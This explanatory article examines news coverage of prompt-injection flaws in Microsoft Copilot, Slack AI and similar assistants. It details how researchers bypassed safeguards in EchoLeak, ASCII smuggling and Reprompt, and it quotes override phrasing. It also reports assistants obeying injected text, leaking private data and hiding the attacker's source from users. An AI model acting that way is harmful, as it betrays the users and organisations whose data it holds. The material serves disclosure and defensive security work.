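# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on prompt injection in AI assistants and workplace copilots

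## Lakshmanan, The Hacker News and how prompt injection works

Ravie Lakshmanan covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site. The site has repeatedly covered prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI assistant follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It has reported on flaws of this kind that security researchers found in Microsoft Copilot, Slack AI, ChatGPT and Google Gemini.

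Lakshmanan's undated personal page lists a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University and a bachelor's in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering. It also lists jobs as a programmer at Infosys and Goldman Sachs, a financial technology reporter at Financial Planning, and a software engineer building news products for the Indian site Scroll.in. When he wrote the page, he was working for both The Hacker News and Logically, where he analysed open-source intelligence and disinformation. The Next Web, a technology news site, still carries his security stories from about 2019, including one on the theft of customers' payment details from Macy's website and one on 146 flaws in apps pre-installed on Android phones.

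Mohit Kumar founded The Hacker News in November 2010. The figure of 50 million readers a year comes from the site's *About* page, which describes an audience ranging from corporate security chiefs to enthusiasts. The company sells advertising and sponsored articles. Its contacts for news tips include an address in the name "ravie". The Hacker News has no connection with Hacker News, the discussion forum that the start-up investor Y Combinator runs.

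### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An AI assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to generate text in response to written input. When someone asks the assistant to summarise an email, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one input. The model receives this input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and generates a continuation.

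A language model receives commands and data by the same route, so it may obey an email that says "delete everything". An ordinary mail program would only display the message, because it receives commands separately from data. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but that they will also follow instructions from somebody other than the user. He took the term from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Database programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for language models that works every time.

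Developers try to teach models to rank instructions by their source. *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), summarises the order that several vendors use. The provider's own instructions rank near the top, the user's message in the middle, and web pages, retrieved documents and uploaded files at the bottom, with no authority. Models learn this ranking from examples, so they usually follow it, but not always. An attacker can keep rewording a text until one version works. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible texts of 50 tokens, far more than any tester could try. Willison scorns filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it,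 a position that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have taken publicly since late 2025.

### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's message and d is the data that the software fetches, such as emails and web pages. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is in u, entered through the assistant's own input box. In indirect prompt injection, it is in d.

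The same model can give different answers to the same input, so Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's task as searching for the text most likely to produce the desired result. An attack that works one time in ten may therefore be good enough for someone who can send a thousand emails.

Direct injection came first. People typed instructions into chatbots to expose the developer's hidden prompt or get round its rules. The attacker was generally also the user, but an attacker can trick somebody else into pasting the instructions, for instance by adding them to a passage that the victim copies from a website.

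Willison thinks people now use the term too often for tricks of the first sort. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to talk a model out of its own safety training, and keeps "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis draw a similar boundary, though they count direct attacks as injection when there is an application's or user's instruction to override. The distinction matters in practice because a company that believes the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer from its chatbot may not notice that a stranger can reach its customers' files.

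In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the one typing. Greshake and colleagues studied attackers who have no access to the assistant and instead leave text where it will find it. They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer its behaviour even when a human reader could not see the text.

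Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code. They also described the risks that could follow as companies connected models to mailboxes. An email could instruct an assistant to collect private data and send it out, or to copy the instructions into new emails and so spread them to other mailboxes.

Workplace assistants are more exposed to prompt injection because most of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker's email can therefore reach the model without the employee ever opening it, as long as the search system retrieves it as relevant to something the employee asks.

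### How stolen data gets out

For prompt injection to lead to data theft, an assistant must have three things that Willison together calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has the first two because it reads private mail and anyone can send it some. The way to communicate with the outside is often an ordinary image.

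Suppose a mailbox holds a message with a six-digit login code, 482913. A stranger sends another message containing text that leads the assistant to end its next answer with an image whose address includes the code. When the user asks what came in this morning, the assistant writes a summary, followed by an image address made up of the name of the stranger's server and 482913. The user's browser requests the file at that address from the server, as it does for any picture on a web page. The server routinely logs the request, and the stranger reads the code in the log. This works even if the image does not exist. The user sees a normal summary, perhaps with a broken-image symbol underneath.

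A clickable link can carry the same number in the same way, but the browser requests the address only when the user clicks. This one-click attack needs a label that somebody will want to click, and a cautious reader may decline. In a zero-click attack, the browser makes the request by itself as soon as the answer appears. The term "zero-click" can mislead slightly, since the victim in the example still had to ask the assistant a question. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) treats EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025) as a longer version of a trick he had already seen in a dozen products.

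Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. An email assistant has to read mail, and no one can stop strangers from sending it, so vendors usually try to block the ways data can be sent out. They may restrict the links that an assistant can display, or set a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list that tells the browser which addresses a page may load images and other content from. By June 2025, Willison had collected cases from ChatGPT, Google Bard (now Gemini), Slack and Microsoft Copilot, among many others, and found that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. Such a fix protects users against that particular attack but leaves the model as vulnerable to injected text as before, so an attacker who finds another way to send data out can steal it again.

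### Use by real attackers in 2026

Researchers had demonstrated all this many times before anyone measured how often it happens outside the laboratory. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published one of the first large counts, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, largely by hand, they kept 12,075 genuine cases on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million.

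Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, supplied further cases and brought the total to 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues then sorted the cases by purpose, and a case could have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system, mostly by asking for garbage output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
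| Exposing automated visitors as AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Thirteen cases, fewer than one in a thousand, aimed at theft, and nine of those asked only for the developer's hidden instructions. Site operators had put most of the injected text on their own pages, often to annoy or repel the programs that harvest their content. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

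Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the texts work. They gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and asked for a summary of the page each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, about 1.6%. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. Small models followed the instruction most often, in 8% of runs, when they received the page as plain text, without the markup that would have shown the instruction was hidden. Some of the apparent resistance in other formats occurred because the pages were too long for the model to process.

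These figures are a minimum. The search relied on known, mostly English phrases, so it would have missed disguised wording and pages that show their instructions only to AI visitors. It also covered only public web pages, not private email, where an attacker seeking a company's secrets would be more likely to write. Activity may have grown since then, as Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

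The evidence on prompt injection in email comes from security firms, which see a great deal of email but also sell protection against attacks. For much of 2026, they found attackers aiming prompt injections at spam filters rather than at victims' assistants. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote for the email security firm Sublime Security, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections the firm was seeing tried to make AI security tools pass a message as harmless. A researcher named Wescott told the trade publication IT Brew about a few dozen such cases in one week, and added that "we did not see it work".

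It is easy to overestimate the scale of prompt injection, as a count that Microsoft (2026) published on 3 September shows. Its researchers searched for emails with instructions in invisible "tag" characters, a little-used set that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. Mail programs don't display these characters, but a model can read them as text. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million on 9 February. The researchers opened a sample and found no instructions to any AI. A phishing operation offering business loans had inserted single invisible characters into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. Microsoft attributed about 96% of the flagged volume to this pattern.

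Clearer cases appeared in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and their AI assistant. The email included a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message. It also contained hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as genuine or urgent in its summary. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was.

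*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud, observed by Sublime Security on 22 October, that used the assistant more directly. The messages went mainly to financial controllers, impersonated a cybersecurity company and enclosed invoices for around $88,000. Invisible tag characters, this time containing a real instruction, told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to what looked like the target's own accounts-payable address, where a clerk or an automated process might pay it. The scheme needed only an agent with permission to forward mail, without secret data or an image address. Sublime Security published its report four days later. It had tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent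 considers attacks on inbox agents to be in an experimental phase, and expects their number to depend on how many organisations let such agents act on mail as well as read it.

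## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025

EchoLeak is a method of stealing data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. The Israeli start-up Aim Security named the method and made it public on 11 June 2025. Lakshmanan reported it for The Hacker News the next day, under the headline *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*.

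### Lakshmanan's article

As is usual in trade reports on security flaws, the article begins with the facts that readers may have to act on and ends with loosely related research. Lakshmanan opens with the claim that attackers could take sensitive data from Copilot's context "sans any user interaction". The context is all the input the model receives when it writes an answer, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has fetched.

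Lakshmanan lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws, with a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, customers did not need to take any action, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Lakshmanan quotes a sentence from Microsoft's advisory and adds that the flaw brought the company's list of fixes for June to 68.

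Lakshmanan quotes Aim three times, on how the attack works without the user's awareness, on the openings it offers to extortionists, and on how it turns the model against itself to pick out the most sensitive data. Between the quotations he sets out four steps:

1. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email to an employee's Outlook inbox.
2. The employee asks Copilot a business question, such as a request to summarise an earnings report.
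3. Copilot's retrieval system puts the attacker's email into the model's context together with sensitive internal data.
4. Copilot leaks the data to the attacker through Teams and SharePoint addresses.

He labels the fourth step "Retrieval", which is confusing, because the retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation happens in the third.

About half of the article concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. Simcha Kosman of the security firm CyberArk had found that an attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in any part of its technical specification, or have the tool return a fake error message that leads the model to open secret files. Researchers at Invariant Labs had shown that a bug report posted on a public GitHub project could lead a developer's assistant to leak private code. Lakshmanan also describes how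 a malicious website can reach MCP tools on a visitor's network by making the browser mistake the site for a local one. These attacks are separate from EchoLeak, but the connection is reasonable, since Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that his biggest concern was similar flaws in other agents, including those that use MCP (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

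### How the attack got past four safeguards

Ravia (2025), Aim's head of research, gives a much fuller account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Only employees can query Copilot, but it draws its answers from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and anyone can send them an email. Microsoft had foreseen the danger and built several safeguards, but Aim's researchers bypassed four of them.

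Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program meant to detect injected instructions in incoming text and keep them from reaching the model. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as if they were for the recipient, and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Business emails often contain such requests, and the classifier let this one through. Lakshmanan thinks such classifiers are hard to train because there are few good collections of real injections and attackers can endlessly vary the subject, tone and language.

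The researchers then needed a way to get data out, and began with a link whose address would contain the stolen data. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown also lets a writer put the address in a separate place, like a footnote. Copilot did not remove links written this way, so Aim's attack now needed only one click from the user.

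To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image in the same footnote style, since browsers request images automatically, as in the earlier login code example. This time the Content Security Policy blocked the request, because it allowed mostly Microsoft's own addresses and not the attacker's server.

So the researchers searched the permitted services for one that would forward a request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, had a function that fetches content from other addresses, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams function did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then sent a request to the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

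An alert employee might still have noticed a stranger's email in the list of sources that Copilot gives with its answers. But the researchers' email asked the "recipient" not to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot did not mention it. According to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim might have noticed only something like a broken image.

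The gaps in link removal and in the Content Security Policy were ordinary web software faults, which a vendor can fix once it knows of them. The failures of the classifier and the source list came from the way models process text and are harder to repair. Ravia's team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

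### How the researchers got Copilot to retrieve the email

The attack could work only if Copilot fetched the email when answering a question. Ravia isn't certain how Copilot searches but assumes it works as many such systems do. These systems turn each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with texts on similar subjects close together. They do the same with the user's question and fetch the pieces nearest to it. A short email has a single position, so only questions on roughly the same subject will bring it up. The systems split a long email into chunks, each with its own position, and any one of them may be close enough to the question to be fetched.

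Aim's researchers wrote one long email in many sections. They presented each section as a guide to a different everyday subject, such as onboarding new staff or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every one. Lakshmanan calls the technique "RAG spraying".

The researchers had also considered a subtler method, making random changes to a text, such as replacing an s with a 5. These changes should hardly affect what a language model understands but may greatly change the text's embedding. The researchers tested this on one of OpenAI's embedding models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not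 predict the altered copies' embeddings. The everyday headings were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often everyday questions would have triggered the attack.

### LLM scope violation

The core of the attack is an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The EchoLeak email contained a request for the most sensitive information in the context, although an email from outside the company should have had no access to the company's internal data.

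Ravia classes EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but wants the narrower term "scope violation" because a narrower term has helped programmers before. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Once programmers singled out overflows in one area of memory, the stack, they could build a specific defence against them. A term for scope violations might likewise help developers build a check for external text that makes an assistant access internal data.

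Lakshmanan writes that a scope violation "paves the way for indirect prompt injection", which gets the relation backwards. In Ravia's account, the injection comes first, and the injected instructions cause the scope violation.

### From discovery to publication

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
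| May | Microsoft finds further problems and deploys a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish |
| 12 June | The Hacker News publishes Lakshmanan's article |
| 10 July | The US National Vulnerability Database adds its own severity score |

This was a coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the vendor first and publish once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Gruss told Goldman that Aim's team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functions internally. He said Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which he considered very long for a flaw of this sort. He thought the delay came partly from the novelty of the problem, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The date of the final fix is slightly uncertain, because Reddy and Gujral put it in May, while five months from January could run into June.

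Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Lakshmanan tells readers they don't need to do anything, though his mention of the June list of fixes might still lead some to look for an update. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and that it has added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

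### What "zero-click" means here

EchoLeak, like the earlier login-code example, worked only if the victim asked the assistant a question. Lakshmanan includes this in his four steps, which is hard to reconcile with "sans any user interaction" in his opening sentence. The victim did not have to open the email, click a link or ask about the message. But someone who never used Copilot would have lost nothing, and the attacker had to wait for a question that caused Copilot to fetch the email.

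Ravia words this more carefully, writing that the attack does not depend on any "specific" user behaviour. Aim Security dropped that qualification in a press release on the day of publication, claiming that data could be stolen "without any user interaction". TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* restored some of it with "(almost)". Lakshmanan's account is more useful than Fortune's in one respect, because his steps show what triggers the attack. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background and acting on what it finds without a question from the user.

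According to Lakshmanan, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched. A contract that the employee had access to would have been out of reach at that moment if Copilot had not fetched it and nobody had mentioned it in the conversation.

### What the article leaves out

Lakshmanan gives no date before the week of publication. He reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, but not that it had remained open for at least four months after Aim reported it in January. The January date was easy to find, since Fortune, Willison and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) all gave it on 11 June.

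Lakshmanan also omits most of the safeguards. He mentions the Teams and SharePoint addresses but not the Content Security Policy that made them necessary, and he does not distinguish the SharePoint route, which needed the victim's cooperation, from the Teams route, which did not. He leaves out the classifier, the removal of links and the suppressed source. A reader could conclude that Copilot had no protection against injected instructions. In fact, Microsoft had built several layers of protection and one small company had got through them, which is more worrying.

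Lakshmanan also does not mention that Aim sells protection against attacks of this kind. The press release announced EchoLeak together with the launch of Aim's research division and promoted the company's security platform. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers for customers, offers "real-time guardrails" against scope violations for any AI agent. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it as critical, but claims that rest on Aim's word alone, such as the claim that no existing public safeguard stops scope violations, call for caution. Lakshmanan does not repeat Aim's frequent claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens with that claim, calling it "a world first".

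Aim's documents are inconsistent about whether administrators could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have done so. On the customers' page, Aim notes that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails or use labels that protect sensitive data. The second statement suggests that some customers had a defence, though it would have made the assistant less useful. Lakshmanan mentions neither statement.

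Lakshmanan wrote his report within about a day, so it would be unfair to expect it to reconstruct a long technical paper. His readers mainly needed to know whether the flaw affected them and whether they had to act, and he answers both questions in the second paragraph. But given the space he devotes to MCP, he had room for a sentence on the January report and a clause on Aim's product.

### Two severity scores

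Most readers saw Microsoft's score of 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which makes its own assessments, gave the flaw 7.5, or "high" rather than "critical". The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on the tracking site CVEfeed, shows that the NVD added its score four weeks after Lakshmanan's article, so he could not have reported it.

The full record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows where the two assessments part. Both treat the attack as equally easy to carry out, over the internet, without an account and with no user interaction, which gives 3.9 for exploitability. Both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft adds a low loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could also tamper with something, and considers that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Its impact figure is therefore 4.7, against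 the NVD's 3.6. CVSS adds exploitability and impact, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes:

- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3
- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Neither assessment supports Aim's description of EchoLeak as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". The attack threatened the secrecy of the data far more than its accuracy.

### How one sentence travelled

Lakshmanan gives no source for his statement that there was no evidence of malicious use, but it probably comes from Microsoft's advisory. A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "No". A Microsoft spokesperson also told Goldman that the company had dealt with the flaw before it affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 14 June, according to GCVE.

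The security company Tenable links to the article in *CVE-2025-32711*, and Reddy and Gujral list it under Lakshmanan's name in their paper's bibliography. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material about two months after the disclosure, relied mostly on Aim for the mechanism, and state that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. Yet they refer to coverage "in our tests" when discussing their comparison of defences, which they label as theoretical. They also write that strict separation of outside text from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but in the comparison they mark that measure as failing against zero-click theft. Their title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The product was real, but the only known use of the attack was Aim's proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers with no victims.

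Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft stated there was no evidence of exploitation, citing Lakshmanan. They are very likely right that the statement came from Microsoft, but Lakshmanan's sentence does not name Microsoft as its source, so readers cannot use the citation to check what Microsoft said.

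## Other flaws in workplace assistants: Microsoft Copilot and Slack AI

Four other attacks on Microsoft Copilot and Slack AI each required the victim to click a link, which EchoLeak did not. In the two from 2024, the assistant showed the victim the link, and clicking it sent the stolen data out. In the two from 2026, the click started the attack by delivering the attacker's instructions to the assistant. The Hacker News published articles on the three Copilot attacks, but it is unconfirmed whether Lakshmanan wrote them.

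### ASCII smuggling in Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found a way to make Copilot hide stolen data inside an ordinary-looking link. He had the model write the data in invisible "tag" characters, which mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so the victim could not see what the link contained. The same characters later turned up in phishing emails.

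The attacker first had to get an email or shared document into the material that Copilot reads. Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot* sets out what happened next:

1. The user asks Copilot about the email or document, which contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Copilot follows them and searches for another message, such as one with a login code.
3. Copilot adds the text of that message, in tag characters, to a link to the attacker's server and invites the user to click.
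4. The user clicks, the browser sends the whole address to the server, and the attacker decodes the hidden part.

Rehberger had already shown that a Word document could turn Copilot into a scammer, but he was surprised that injected text could also start new searches without the user's consent. This put everything Copilot could find for that user at risk, not just the message the user had asked about. In his demonstrations he extracted sales figures and the codes that Slack sends to confirm a login. In 2023 he had reported that Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, could leak data through automatically loaded images. Microsoft stopped images from loading automatically, so he had to use a link instead. He included a worked example in the email for Copilot to copy, to help it with the unusual characters.

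An attacker could also aim the email at one person. Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, as Rehberger notes in *Trust No AI* (2024), so the instructions can stay inactive until, say, the finance director asks about the message.

Rehberger reported the hidden characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the case the next day as low severity. He objected that the trick would be more serious as part of a longer attack, but got no reply. On 10 February he sent a complete demonstration, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. He planned to present the attack at a conference in April, but dropped the plan when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. Microsoft was still working on a fix on 16 May, and by 2 July the attack no longer worked. Microsoft never told Rehberger what it had changed, although he noticed that Copilot no longer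 displayed links. Prompt injection was still possible.

Rehberger presented the attack at the HITCON conference on 24 August. His blog post followed on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*. The Hacker News published its report the next day, as the listing in Vumetric's *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw That Enabled Data Theft from Microsoft 365* (2024) shows.

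The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* accurately describes the attack in three steps and warns that it could expose login codes. It mentions only a shared document as the starting point, although Rehberger also started the attack with an email, which any stranger can send. On timing, it reports only that Microsoft fixed the issues "following responsible disclosure in January 2024". It omits that Microsoft dismissed the January report, that this report covered only part of the attack, and that the fix took at least four months. The quoted wording is easy to misread as describing a fast fix, and the security company Bitdefender did describe Microsoft as acting quickly after January.

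The second half of the article covers other weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot products. The security firm Zenity had shown that an attacker could control Copilot's answers by planting documents, and that one who had already broken into a mailbox could use Copilot to write phishing emails in the owner's style. The Hacker News calls the first attack "remote code execution", a term that normally means running programs on someone else's computer. But in its example Copilot leads users to phishing pages, which requires control only of what the assistant writes. The article also passes on a warning about chatbots that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and publish without a login. Anyone who knows such a bot's name or address might be able to extract sensitive information from it.

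### Slack AI, August 2024

In the same month, PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products its customers buy, found that a message in a public Slack channel could extract data from a private one. Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's workspace by searching the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user has never joined.

The main example in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* is an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another. A developer stores the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but cannot see that channel. So the attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts a message there with instructions for Slack AI to answer any request for the key with an error notice and a link for logging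 in again, with the key in the link's address. The attacker does not know the key, so the message contains a placeholder for Slack AI to replace with the real one.

When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both the developer's note and the attacker's message. Slack AI then writes the error notice with the link, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

The developer would have had trouble tracing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. The EchoLeak attacker had to ask Copilot not to mention the malicious email, but Slack AI omitted the attacker's message from its citations without being asked. In a second demonstration, Slack AI put an ordinary phishing link into a summary of a manager's messages. This time it cited the attacker's channel,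 and PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. After several exchanges, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members of a workspace can search public channels and called this "intended behavior." This was true of the attacker's message, but the key had come from a private channel. Willison (2024) took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem or how serious it was.

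PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, six days after its first report. It said it gave such short notice so that customers could change their settings, because Slack AI had begun to draw on uploaded files and connected drives on 14 August. If an employee downloaded a PDF containing instructions in white text and uploaded it to Slack, the attacker would not need an account. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, so it described this attack as highly likely but untested. Administrators could stop Slack AI from reading files.

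Slack released a patch on the day PromptArmor published. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) wrote that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attacker needed an account, and the victim had to ask a suitable question and click a link, but in a large company thousands of people may have an account. The word "phish" fits the second demonstration better than the first, because a phishing victim normally types a secret into a fake page, and in the first demonstration the developer's key was already in the link.

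Slack did not explain what the patch changed or mention the risk from files. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that a representative of Salesforce, Slack's parent company, did not answer a question about files. The company also did not directly confirm that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor described, though its statement refers to a researcher's blog post of the same date.

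The Hacker News does not appear to have published a separate story on this flaw. Its only known mention of Slack AI is at the end of a list in its January 2026 article on Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Slack AI appears there as one of seven products with indirect prompt injection flaws that could leak data. The entry does not include a date or credit anyone with the discovery, so it is unclear whether it refers to the flaw PromptArmor found. If it does, the flaw was 17 months old by then, and Slack had patched it long before.

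### Reprompt in the consumer Copilot, January 2026

Dolev Taler of the data security company Varonis found Reprompt in Copilot Personal, the version for private users. The attacker only needed to get a logged-in user to click a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site.

Copilot, like several other chatbots, could take a question from the "q" parameter of a web address. When the page opened, Copilot answered the question as if the user had typed it, so whoever wrote the link could write the user's prompt. This counts as direct prompt injection, even though the user did not write the text. Varonis' *Reprompt* calls the technique "parameter-to-prompt" injection and combines it with two others.

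Taler wanted Copilot to put private data into a web address and then open that address, which would send the data to his server. Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason, but Taler got past this safeguard by disguising the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. This safeguard applied only to the first request, so Taler told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on its first attempt and sent it on the second. Varonis calls this the "double-request" technique.

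The "chain-request" technique let the attacker continue the theft. After Copilot opened the address, the attacker's server replied with another instruction, a form of indirect prompt injection, and Copilot followed it. In Varonis's demonstration, the server requested in turn the user's local time, location, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. It could choose each request based on earlier answers. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab. Inspecting the original link would have revealed only the first instruction, because the rest came from the server.

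Varonis contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because Reprompt did not require the victim to type a prompt. But Reprompt did require the victim to click a link, which EchoLeak did not, so neither attack was easier in every respect.

The Hacker News explains the three techniques clearly, but its opening sentence describes an attack on "chatbots like Microsoft Copilot" that works "while bypassing enterprise security controls entirely". Three paragraphs later, it reports that the attack does not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both claims come from Varonis.

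They are compatible if "enterprise security controls" means the tools an employer uses to protect a work computer where somebody opens Copilot Personal. A filter that checks only where a link leads would accept Microsoft's own site, and software that monitors prompts would detect only the first one. But Varonis does not define the phrase or report a test against any company's controls. It shows itself bypassing only Copilot Personal's safeguards. The Hacker News uses the phrase without attributing it to Varonis and never uses the name "Copilot Personal", so a hurried reader might well conclude that the workplace product was vulnerable.

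The article reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw but gives no dates. According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it about four and a half months later, on 13 January 2026. The article also does not address whether anyone had used the attack. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported on 15 January that it had found no evidence that anyone had.

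Much of the rest is a list of nine entries on other weaknesses in AI products. Two concern ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise. Most of the others show how far prompt injection had spread beyond chat windows:

- **Coding assistants:** In "Lies-in-the-Loop", an attacker forges the message in which an assistant asks for permission to act, so the user approves malicious code. It affects Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code.
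- **Spreadsheets:** CellShock uses hidden instructions in a data source to make Claude for Excel write a formula that sends the user's data to an attacker.
- **Browsers:** Attackers can get past BrowseSafe, a defence built to protect AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet from prompt injection.
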